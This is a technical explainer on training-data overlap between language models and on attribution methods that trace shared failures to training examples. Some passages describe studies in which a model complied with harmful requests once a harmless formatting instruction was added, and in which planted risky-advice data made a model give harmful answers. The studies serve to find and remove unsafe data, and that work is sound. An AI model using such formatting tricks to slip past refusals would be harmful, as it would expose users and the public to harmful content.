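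Developers also use sequence matching to check whether test questions were in the training data. A model that memorised a question and its answer can get it right even if it couldn't otherwise answer it. If two models both memorised part of a benchmark, their results will understate how often they fail together on new tasks. If only one did, the two models will look more different than they are. The amount of leakage can vary widely between datasets. Elazar and colleagues found all the test questions of COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, in RedPajama, but under 1% of them in C4. They searched for the questions but not the answers, so it's unclear how many answers a model could have memorised.

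Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 developers' main models, using results released before September 2024. Only nine had disclosed enough to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four had released the data itself, and five had published an analysis or described how they removed test questions beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also note that GPT-4 solved all 10 programming problems in a set from before 2021 but none in a newer set, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. An analyst comparing two models should similarly test both on recent questions before relying on either model's benchmark results.

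### What outsiders can learn about closed models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, in which providers name the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most text. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that providers can disclose less about licensed data. The duty took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

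Compliance was poor during the first year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that they had found no training data summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Four of the five summaries they could review passed their assessment, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. Later that month, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary or taken part in its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

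Even complete summaries would allow only a rough comparison. Suppose two developers both list Common Crawl and each keeps a tenth of it. If they chose pages independently, their selections would overlap by about 10%. The overlap might be nearly total if they used the same quality filter, and almost zero if one wanted program code and the other wanted news. A list of sources doesn't distinguish these cases. It can still show that two models' training data isn't independent, which is useful to an operator considering paying extra for independence.

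California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range, so the summaries are too coarse for calculating overlap. The disclosure about synthetic data may be more useful, since it could prompt an analyst to ask which model generated the data.

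Transparency indices measure how much companies disclose about their models. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Analysts can use an index to identify developers worth approaching for information, but two developers' high scores don't indicate how similar their corpora are.

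Outsiders can also run a membership test, which checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues describe three approaches. The tester can give the model the start of a passage and see whether it reproduces the rest. If the model's word probabilities are available, the tester can check whether the passage contains few words with unusually low probabilities, which suggests that the model has seen it. Or the tester can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's questions in their published order than in other orders. These methods rely on assumptions that may not hold, such as that the text appeared often enough to leave a trace, and a developer can train a model not to reveal what it memorised.

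Applying a membership test to two models compounds its errors. Suppose each corpus contains 10% of the passages under test, chosen independently, so that 1% are in both. The test flags 60% of the passages that a model trained on and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 2.25% of passages for both models, but only 16% of those will be in both corpora.

The true figure could be even lower, because the test can make the same mistake on both models. A passage full of stock phrases is easy for any model to predict, so the test may wrongly flag it as training data for both. The tester can estimate how often this happens by running the test on similar passages written after both models finished training. For two closed commercial models, the tests can support a claim that certain well-known texts were in both corpora, but they can't provide an overlap percentage.

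### What an overlap figure leaves out

Even an accurate measure of shared training data doesn't show whether the shared text changed either model's behaviour. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, studied puzzles such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", where the model must work out who was heavy. One early model, BERT, answered 79% of the puzzles correctly when its training text contained a related sentence, and 70% when it didn't. But models gained nothing on the 29 puzzles with the most overlap. The training text contained exact copies of 26 of these, without the answers. A differently worded sentence with "she" was more useful, because "she" couldn't refer to the man lifting.

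Shared text can also make models better. Alrashed and Orabona trained a model on only the Arabic documents that at least two corpora had kept, and it scored slightly higher than one trained on the best single corpus (0.161 against 0.154). They explain this by treating each corpus's filters as an independent vote on quality. The votes aren't fully independent, since one of the corpora, CulturaX, incorporates an earlier web collection, and several come from Common Crawl. Still, the result suggests that sharing good text can reduce co-failure, so removing it to make two models more different could make them fail together more often.

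Overlap figures also leave out how heavily each developer weighted the shared text. Developers repeat material they value. According to Elazar and colleagues, more than 60% of the documents in The Pile are duplicates, because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. In the earlier example of corpora of 10 trillion and 1 trillion tokens, if the developer of the larger one trains on the shared 0.8 trillion tokens five times and the rest once, the shared text makes up 4 of 13.2 trillion training tokens, or 30%, rather than 8%. Developers rarely publish how often they repeat each source, and an analyst who has only the list of documents can't work it out.

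Two corpora can also contain the same error in different words, either because it is a common misconception or because both include answers from the same third model. The second case is probably becoming more common as web crawls take in more machine-written text. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the most frequent websites in their collections and removed those that consisted mostly of machine-written, machine-translated or garbled text. In the collections they inspected by hand, this removed 1% of texts from the 2021 and 2022 crawls and 15% from the 2024 crawl.

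To estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's answer, researchers use training data attribution, which a later section describes.

### Material that no corpus contains

Models can also fail together because their training corpora lack the same information. For example, if neither corpus contains the service manual for a certain pump, both models may answer a question about its operating pressure with the figure for a more common pump. A search for shared documents would miss this cause, and the corpora might have no text in common.

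In reliability terms, the missing manual is the root cause. The coupling factor is whatever made both developers leave it out, often a shared source or filter. Common Crawl doesn't collect every page, and a developer who starts with it inherits its gaps. Filters can also remove the same material from different crawls. Alrashed and Orabona point out that C4's rules reject lines that don't end in English punctuation, while another widely copied set requires common English words. Informal Arabic often has no final punctuation, so rules like these would remove a lot of ordinary Arabic writing from any corpus filtered with them.

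Some gaps are only partial. Idahl and colleagues used a language model to label documents by subject. Academic research made up 60% of their German web pages, but only 3% of the German documents in FineWeb2 and 4% of those in HPLT 3.0, another large web collection. About 88% of their German documents, including PDFs, had no MinHash match in any of the three public datasets they checked. FineWeb2 still has 22 billion tokens of German academic text, so two models trained on these web collections would know some German scholarship but would probably be weak on the same specialised topics.

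Data that seems to be missing from a corpus may also be mislabelled. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues observe that FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 have no Montenegrin section. Montenegrin is very close to Serbian and Bosnian, and both collections have suspiciously large Bosnian sections, which suggests that their software confuses the languages. Some Montenegrin text may well be there under another label. An analyst should search for distinctive content, such as the names of Montenegrin towns, before concluding that a corpus lacks the language.

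Comparing two corpora can't reveal what both lack. For that, the analyst needs an outside list of what ought to be there, such as a library catalogue, a register of approved medicines or a table of the world's languages. For each entry, the analyst counts the documents in each corpus that mention it, then checks whether the models' shared failures cluster among entries with low counts in both.

With closed models, an analyst can try putting a document the models seem to lack in the prompt. If two models both give the wrong pressure for a pump and both correct it after receiving the pump's manual, they lacked the information but could use it. This doesn't prove that the manual was missing from their training data, because a model can forget a document that appeared only once. Developers can settle that by adding the manual to one model's training data and testing whether its answer changes.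 A later section covers such retraining experiments.

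## Tracing shared failures to particular training examples

Two models can be trained on the same page without either learning anything from it. Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developer removed, added or reweighted particular training examples. If a model gives a wrong drug dose, for example, an analyst can use attribution to rank the documents in its training corpus by their estimated contribution to that answer. Researchers designed these methods for one model at a time, so explaining a failure that two models share takes extra steps.

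### Leaving out one example

The ideal method is leave-one-out retraining. The analyst trains one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without one document, then compares the two on the input that caused the failure. The comparison uses a number, the model output f. For a shared wrong answer, a good choice of f is the model's loss on that answer, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. If the loss is higher without the document, the document made the error more likely.

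This takes at least one training run for every document, and random variation between runs means it takes many more. Suppose the probability of the wrong dose varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and deleting one document lowers it by 1 point. The analyst would need about 200 runs with the document and 200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. That much retraining is impractical for a large language model, so researchers approximate the effect of deleting a document.

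### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example from one trained model, using a formula from classical statistics:

score of example i = ∇f(z)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

- z is the input under investigation, and zᵢ is the i-th training example.
- ∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient of the training loss on example i. It has one number for each parameter, giving how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes.
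- ∇f(z) is the same kind of list for the model output f on the input z.
- H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the total training loss, with a row and a column for each parameter. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.
- λ is a small damping number and I is the identity matrix. Together they keep the inverse from becoming unstable.

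The formula works from right to left. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Giving example i slightly less weight means they no longer cancel. The inverse Hessian converts the difference into a change in the parameters, and ∇f(z) converts that into a change in the output. If f is the loss on the wrong answer, a positive score means that the answer becomes less likely when example i has less weight. Papers use different sign conventions.

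For example, suppose a model has one parameter, its estimate of a dose, and training minimises half the squared error on each document. Three documents give 4 mg and one gives 8 mg, so the trained estimate is 5 mg. The gradient for the 8 mg document is 5 − 8 = −3, and H is 4 because each document contributes 1. Taking f to be the estimate itself and λ to be zero, the score is −0.75, so the predicted estimate without that document is 4.25 mg. Retraining without it would give 4 mg. The formula is slightly off because it calculates the effect of a small reduction in the document's weight and extrapolates to complete removal. With 1,000 documents the error would be negligible.

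Influence functions are harder to apply to large networks. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian, H, would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss is roughly quadratic around it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports that influence functions work well for linear models but can predict poorly for deep networks. Grad-Dot omits the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, which requires less computation. Grad-Sim does the same but first scales the gradients to the same length.

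### Datamodels, TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

Datamodels, developed by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, estimate the effects by retraining. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on the input z. A linear regression then gives each training example a weight, so that the sum of the weights of the examples in a subset predicts the output of a model trained on that subset. A penalty in the regression pushes most weights to zero. The predictions are good, but accurate weights can require tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

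Park and colleagues use the same idea to evaluate other methods. To compute their linear datamodeling score, they retrain a model on each of a set of random subsets of the training data and rank the subsets by the retrained models' outputs. They also rank the subsets by the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in each. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over test inputs. A score of 1 means the method ordered every subset correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

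Suppose a method gives three documents scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the subsets each omit one document.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Documents 1 and 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Documents 1 and 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Documents 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The method ranked the last subset correctly but reversed the other two, so its score is 0.5. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the score in practice. The score depends only on the ordering, so a method can do well without estimating how large any effect is.

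TRAK aims for the accuracy of datamodels with much less computation. It treats the trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, which reduces the problem to logistic regression, where statisticians already have a good formula for estimating the effect of leaving out one example. It shortens the gradients by random projection, which means multiplying them by a table of random numbers that roughly preserves the dot products between them. It also needs only a handful of trained models. On a small image task and a language task, Park and colleagues matched the accuracy of datamodels 100 to 1,000 times faster. The largest language model in which they traced facts had 300 million parameters, far fewer than today's commercial models.

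### Following the training run

Influence functions look only at the finished model, although an example acts on the parameters at the moment when the model trains on it. Trajectory methods start from that moment and follow the effect through the rest of training. If the model processed example i at step t, and training ended at step T, the estimated effect of omitting the example from that step is

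η(t) × ∇f(z; θ(T))ᵀ × [I − η(T−1)H(T−1)] … [I − η(t+1)H(t+1)] × ∇L(zᵢ; θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the model's parameters at step t, η(t) is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move in that step, and H(t) is the Hessian for the examples processed at that step. Each bracket adjusts the original disturbance for one later step of training.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely these estimates match the effect of omitting an example from a step and repeating the rest of the run. They traced the largest correctable error to the formula's assumption that models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure. Developers almost always use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients, so they derived a version of the formula for it. For GPT-2, an early language model they trained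 further on Wikipedia text, the new version raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate. For a Llama model with about one billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. A wrong dose learned early in pretraining is therefore a particularly hard case, since pretraining is long and most of the facts a model knows come from it. The tests also removed each example from only one update, whereas a developer who deletes a document removes it from every pass over the data but leaves any copies in place.

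### Working without the original training run

An outside analyst usually has neither the developer's training program nor the intermediate versions of the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that an analyst with only the final model can ask how sensitive that model is to a training example now, while asking how much the example contributed is a question for someone who can repeat the training.

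Their standard for measuring sensitivity is to continue training from the finished parameters, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the outputs. Repeating this with different random orders and averaging the differences reduces the effect of chance. Wei and colleagues found that simple gradient products can approximate the result well at first but get worse as the further training continues. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the gradient products at their best. Sensitivity can also fail to show where a model learned something. If a model learned a false claim from a document early on and has since seen it confirmed many times, leaving the document out of further training may barely change its outputs.

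If the final model is also closed, the analyst can train a stand-in model, or proxy, on the same data and calculate the scores from it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested TRAK this way, checking the results against 50 retrained versions of the target model. When the target was ResNet-9, a small image network, a proxy with the same design and size had a linear datamodeling score of 0.32. A proxy with the related ResNet-18 design scored 0.10, and a plain network without ResNet's structure scored 0.05. Training the proxy to imitate the target's answers made little difference. With GPT-2 as the target, even a proxy of the same design scored only 0.17.

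Scores from GPT-2 before it had trained on the dataset were about as good as its scores after (0.18 and 0.16). The scores may therefore reflect how documents resemble one another at least as much as what a particular model learned from them. When two models share a failure, similar scores for both could come from the documents alone. The proxy approach also requires the training data, which developers of closed models don't release.

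### Whether the methods find the right documents

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests data attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples, and finding the documents behind a factual answer. No method was best on all three. In choosing fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient methods did no better on average than random selection, while a method that compares the model's internal states, which needs less computation, did slightly better.

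For the second job, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then repeated the test with safe look-alikes added, such as refusals of harmful requests. For the third, they altered names in the supporting documents, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that a method couldn't succeed by matching words. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first two columns show average precision, where 1 is perfect, and the last shows the share of supporting documents among the method's top 50.

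| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with look-alikes | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | not tested | not tested | 0.31 |
| Similar internal states (Rep-Sim) | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gradient product (Grad-Dot) | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gradient similarity (Grad-Sim) | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LESS, a gradient method for fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 | not tested |

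Attribution scores fell sharply when the look-alikes were added, because the methods confused examples that discuss harmful requests with examples that comply with them. The same confusion could mislead a search for the source of a wrong dose, because a page that corrects the error resembles one that makes it. Deleting the page with the correction would do harm.

The choice of method also changes which documents rank highest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately on the ranking of the training data. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task, but the pattern was similar across models. An analyst should therefore try at least two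 kinds of method before drawing conclusions from the top documents.

### A thousand copies of one false claim

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus give the same wrong dose, and a model trained on k of them repeats it with probability 1 − e^(−k/20). Real learning curves have other shapes, but any curve that levels off gives a similar pattern.

| Copies deleted | Copies left | Probability that the model repeats the claim |
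|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 999 | 100% |
| 900 | 100 | 99% |
| 950 | 50 | 92% |
| 990 | 10 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose 1,000 copies of one training example together cause an error. Deleting any one copy changes almost nothing, so even perfect leave-one-out retraining would give each copy a score of practically zero. The 1,000 scores would still add up to practically zero, although deleting all the copies would remove the error.

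Most attribution methods add scores in this way. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that additive scores ignore interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates repeatedly. The error can therefore go in either direction. A similarity-based method may give each of the 1,000 copies a high score because each closely matches the answer, and the total will greatly exaggerate their effect. Copies may also fill the top of its list, hiding a different document that matters.

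Tailor and colleagues instead score a group of training examples by how much more uncertain a model would be about the answer without it. The practical version selects examples one at a time, and once it has selected one copy, the others add little to the score. This gives a more varied list, which helps an analyst find separate sources of an error. To remove the error, the analyst would still need to find every copy by searching for near-duplicates and paraphrases of each selected document.

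Redundancy also affects the standard test, the linear datamodeling score. If each subset is a random half of the corpus, it will contain about 500 copies of the false claim, and every retrained model will repeat it. There is then no real change in behaviour for an attribution method to predict on that input, so the score can't show whether the method found the documents responsible.

### Removing the traced examples and retraining

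The best way to check a list of suspected examples is to retrain the model without the whole group, then compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Part of its post-training used 378,341 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. Afterwards, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but refused the same requests without one.

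To trace this behaviour, the researchers calculated the difference between the model's internal activations for a compliant answer and for a refusal, averaged over 150 prompts. They calculated the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched the average. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful and the compliant answer was marked as better. GPT-4o had graded the answers, so these errors came from automatic labelling and nobody had planted them.

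They removed the top pairs, or switched their labels so that the refusal was preferred, and repeated this stage of training. With the original data, the model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the test requests. The table gives the rate after each intervention.

| How the pairs were chosen | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
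| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Internal activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Toxicity ratings from another model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Removing traced pairs clearly worked better than removing random ones. Switching labels gave the lowest rate, but part of that gain wasn't due to tracing, since switching 30,000 random labels also reduced the rate to 5.0%. Switching also lowered scores on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%. The advantage of internal activations appeared only at the largest size, but ranking all the pairs with them cost about $30 of computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity ratings. *Concept Influence*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, likewise found that simple methods based on a model's internal states ran more than 20 times faster than gradient methods and remained competitive when the training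 and test material were closely matched.

The preferred answers came from 20 language models, and a few of them supplied a disproportionate share of the suspect pairs. Removing every pair from the four most over-represented models cut the harmful rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the method used to identify them. Another developer who trained on answers from the same models could end up with the same fault. Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour in one model family, because few developers release the data and checkpoints needed for this kind of experiment.

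Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with a newer OLMo model. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, training only a small set of added parameters. They then looked for the examples behind seven behaviours that had become more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random, whichever method they used to choose the examples. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests.

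One of their methods did work in a test where they knew which examples caused the failure. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless examples. Removing the 6,000 that a language-model judge rated most suspicious cut harmful answers from 18.7% to zero. Removing the 6,000 with the highest influence scores left 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% left after removing 6,000 at random.

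The failure on ordinary behaviours resembles that of the thousand copies, except that the copies may lie in an earlier stage of training. Fewer than 0.2% of the fine-tuning examples mentioned both feelings or concerns and the word "valid", but removing 10% of the examples didn't make the model use that phrasing less. Fine-tuning on programming problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant would bring them out. Their setup was small, and they say that the explanation needs more investigation. If it is right, an analyst who looks for the source of a shared habit only in the post-training data of two models may find convincing examples that neither model needed to acquire the habit.

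### Extending attribution to two models

An analyst could apply these methods to a shared failure as follows:

1. Collect inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, along with comparison inputs on which only one model fails.
2. For each input, score every document in model A's corpus for its effect on A's loss on the wrong answer. Do the same for model B with B's corpus.
3. Match documents across the corpora, including near-duplicates, and find those that rank high for both models.
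4. Compare the overlap with the overlap on the comparison inputs.
5. Remove the common documents as a group, retrain, and check whether the shared error disappears. Remove a random group of the same size as a control.

The comparison inputs are necessary because two lists for the same question will overlap whatever the models learned. Documents about the drug will rank high for both models because the question is about the drug. If each list contains the top 1,000 of 10 million shared documents, chance would put an average of only 0.1 documents on both. Word matching ignores the model, so it would return identical lists if A and B had the same corpus.

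Requiring a document to appear on both lists also excludes some supporting documents. The best method in the DATE-LM test put 63% of the supporting documents in its top 50. If two models' searches each found 63% and missed documents independently, about 40% would appear on both lists. The searches would probably tend to miss the same documents, which would make the loss smaller.

No published study appears to have traced failures shared by separately trained language models through both of their corpora. The closest method is *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022), which was designed to find differences between two ways of training on the same dataset. For each test input, it calculates datamodel weights under both procedures, giving two lists of how much every training example matters. It then subtracts from the first list the part that points in the same direction as the second,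 and looks for patterns in what remains.

Shah and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without random cropping and flipping. ModelDiff picked out a group of images of spiders on webs. Adding a web to random images then raised confidence that the image showed a spider by 15% in the classifiers trained with cropping and flipping, compared with 1% in the others. An analyst of shared failures would want the part that ModelDiff subtracts, which contains the examples that influence both models. Keeping that part would be a simple change to the calculation, but the method needs the same training set for both models and would need many training runs for each training procedure.

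High scores for a document in both models don't determine how much it contributes to the interaction in the four-way comparison. The interaction is the average over all inputs of a(x)b(x), the product of the increases in each model's probability of failure. Scores are usually in units of loss or log-odds, and the same score can mean quite different changes in probability. Suppose some shared data raises the log-odds of a wrong answer by 2 in both models. If each model would otherwise have been wrong 5% of the time, its failure rate rises to 28%, and the product is 0.053. If each would have been wrong 90% of the time, the rate rises to 98.5%, and the product is only 0.007, so the same scores correspond to a contribution about seven times smaller.

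An analyst could convert accurate scores to probabilities, multiply the two models' probabilities for each input, and average the products. The average would have to cover all inputs, because joint failures alone leave out the questions on which the shared data helped. The scores would also have to be accurate for the whole group of shared documents, which redundancy makes unlikely. If both models' scores rise for any document on the same topic, the errors in the scores are correlated and the products will be too high.

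Redundancy can make the interaction zero even when both models learned the error from shared documents. Suppose 500 documents with the wrong dose are in both corpora, and A's corpus contains another 500 of its own. Deleting the shared documents from B's corpus corrects B. Deleting them from A's corpus changes nothing, because the other 500 are enough to teach A the error. So a(x) and the interaction on that question are both zero, although a search would link both wrong answers to the same 500 documents. The operator could fix the joint failure by retraining B without those documents, but not by retraining A without them.

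## Retraining models with the shared data changed

Counterfactual retraining means training a model again with only the data changed, then comparing the two versions' behaviour. It directly measures the effects that attribution scores only estimate. To study a shared failure, the analyst trains models A and B each with and without the shared data S, which gives the four combinations that the interaction formula needs. The obstacles are the cost of training and random variation between training runs.

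### What to change and what to hold fixed

Models can still learn an error from copies left in the training data. The shared data to be changed, S, should therefore include every copy and paraphrase of the error that the analyst can find, or a whole source such as a medical forum. Changing a larger S is more likely to affect the models' behaviour but makes it harder to tell which part of the data was responsible.

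Removing S makes the corpus smaller, so a model trained once on the remaining text may get slightly worse at everything. Repeating some of the remaining text keeps the total constant but gives the repeated text more influence. When S is only a few per cent of the corpus, repetition probably distorts the results less.

Replacing S avoids this problem, but the result then depends on what replaces it. Swapping forum posts for medical textbooks tests whether textbooks would have been better, while swapping them for posts from a different forum tests whether these particular posts matter. An operator considering buying a second model usually wants something closer to the textbook test, since another developer's corpus would differ in the kinds of text it contains as well as in the specific documents.

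The analyst can also add S to corpora that lack it, using planted errors like those in a positive control. Planted errors may be easier or harder to learn than errors that occur naturally on the web, so the size of the effect may differ for natural errors.

Whichever change the analyst makes, they should also train a control model with the same change made to an equal amount of randomly chosen text. Every version should have the same network design and size, number of training tokens, learning rate, post-training and test. Post-training also needs checking because it can reintroduce content from S. If the developer post-trains a model on the answers of another model that learned the wrong dose from S, the version "without S" can still learn the error from those answers.

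### How much two runs on the same data differ

An analyst who trains each version once can't separate the effect of changing the shared data from chance. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured this chance variation by training ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a description. It was 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions.

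Small test sets therefore make the problem worse. When Madaan and colleagues also scored HellaSwag on 100 selected questions instead of the full 10,042, the standard deviation rose about tenfold, to 2.06 points. An analyst who saves money by using a small test set may have to spend far more on extra training runs.

Scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers were much steadier than accuracy. Across the ten runs, average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 46 times its standard deviation, and the average probability score was 381 times its own. But a score can also be steady because the models have learned almost nothing that the test can detect. This happened on MMLU, where the probability score was 348 times its standard deviation even though the ten models were right only 25.9% of the time and guessing would give 25%. A better way to choose a score is to plant a known error and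 see whether the score changes by more than it varies between runs.

Smaller models appear to vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models across eight random seeds. The differences remained substantial when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters varied, although accuracy on HellaSwag was again relatively stable.

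A single training run can show an effect in the wrong direction. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training a model on an artificial language before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the average gains on practical tasks were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one run would have given the right answer. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit. Models without the extra training differed from each other by up to 1.6 points on the same test.

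Single runs are nevertheless common, because repeated runs are so expensive. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed pretraining, gives results from one seed per configuration and cites other recent studies that do the same. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also relies on single runs, but includes a check on the variation that takes little compute. The researchers took one model 90% of the way through training and finished it three times on separate data. The average scores were nearly identical (55.7, 55.5 and 55.6), though accuracy on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Three models that share the first 90% of their training should resemble each other, so this check probably understates the variation between full runs.

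For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally went much the same way whatever the seed, but some runs were outliers. With three runs per condition, one outlier is a third of the evidence, so analysts should publish every run's result, not just the averages.

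All these figures concern how many questions a model gets wrong. Two runs with equal accuracy can still fail on different questions, and that is the variation that matters for co-failure.

### What the experiment would cost

Three runs of each version is a reasonable minimum, because it gives at least some idea of how much results vary between runs. Training two models with and without S, three times per version, takes 12 runs. Each arrangement then has nine pairs of runs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in three of them.

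Each of Madaan and colleagues' 12 training runs used 256 A100 GPUs, a type of AI chip, for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. All 12 runs add up to about 180,000 GPU-hours, which would occupy the same 256 chips for a month and cost about $370,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Each run covered only 210 billion tokens, while the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 4.6 trillion.

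| Size of model | Training tokens | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 100 billion | 745 (H200) | 8,900 |
| 7 billion parameters | 210 billion | 15,300 (A100) | 183,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | 4.6 trillion (scaled up) | 335,000 (A100) | 4 million |

The figure for the smallest model comes from a study by Chang and colleagues, described below. The rows are only roughly comparable because an H200 is a newer and faster chip than an A100.

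A study needs fewer training runs if its two models have recipes that differ at most in whether they include S. Three runs with S and three without can then represent both models, as long as the analyst never pairs a run with itself. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of failing on an input and S has no effect. Pairing each run with all three runs in its group, including itself, would give an average apparent interaction of 0.17 on that input instead of zero, because the two members of a self-pair always fail together.

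Another way to reduce training compute is to train one model most of the way and then branch it, changing the data only for the last part. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro in which branches of one run that differed only in their last 1% of tokens refused requests differently after identical post-training. But branches share most of a training run, which makes them fail on the same inputs for reasons unrelated to S. They are therefore useful for testing whether a model responds to S, but much less useful for estimating how often separately trained models would fail together.

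### Identical samples against separate ones

Bommasani and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022 with models small enough to train many times. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit contracts, one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another whether it exceeded 2,000. On US census survey data, three models predicted a person's employment, income relative to the poverty threshold, and health insurance. They counted a joint failure when every model was wrong about the same person.

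The experiment compared models trained on the same n records with models that each trained on a separate set of n records from the same dataset. Every model therefore trained on the same amount and kind of data, and only the overlap differed. The researchers repeated the comparison with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials (five samples of data with five training runs each).

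Models trained on the same records generally failed together more often, relative to the rate expected from independent failures, than models trained on separate records. Individual error rates were nearly identical in the two arrangements. There were exceptions, including cases where the models with separate records failed together more often. The gap also shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source contain nearly the same information.

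Both arrangements used the same kind of data from the same source, so the experiment changed only the particular records, like replacing one forum's posts with another's. It does not show how much the models would have differed if they had learned from different kinds of data.

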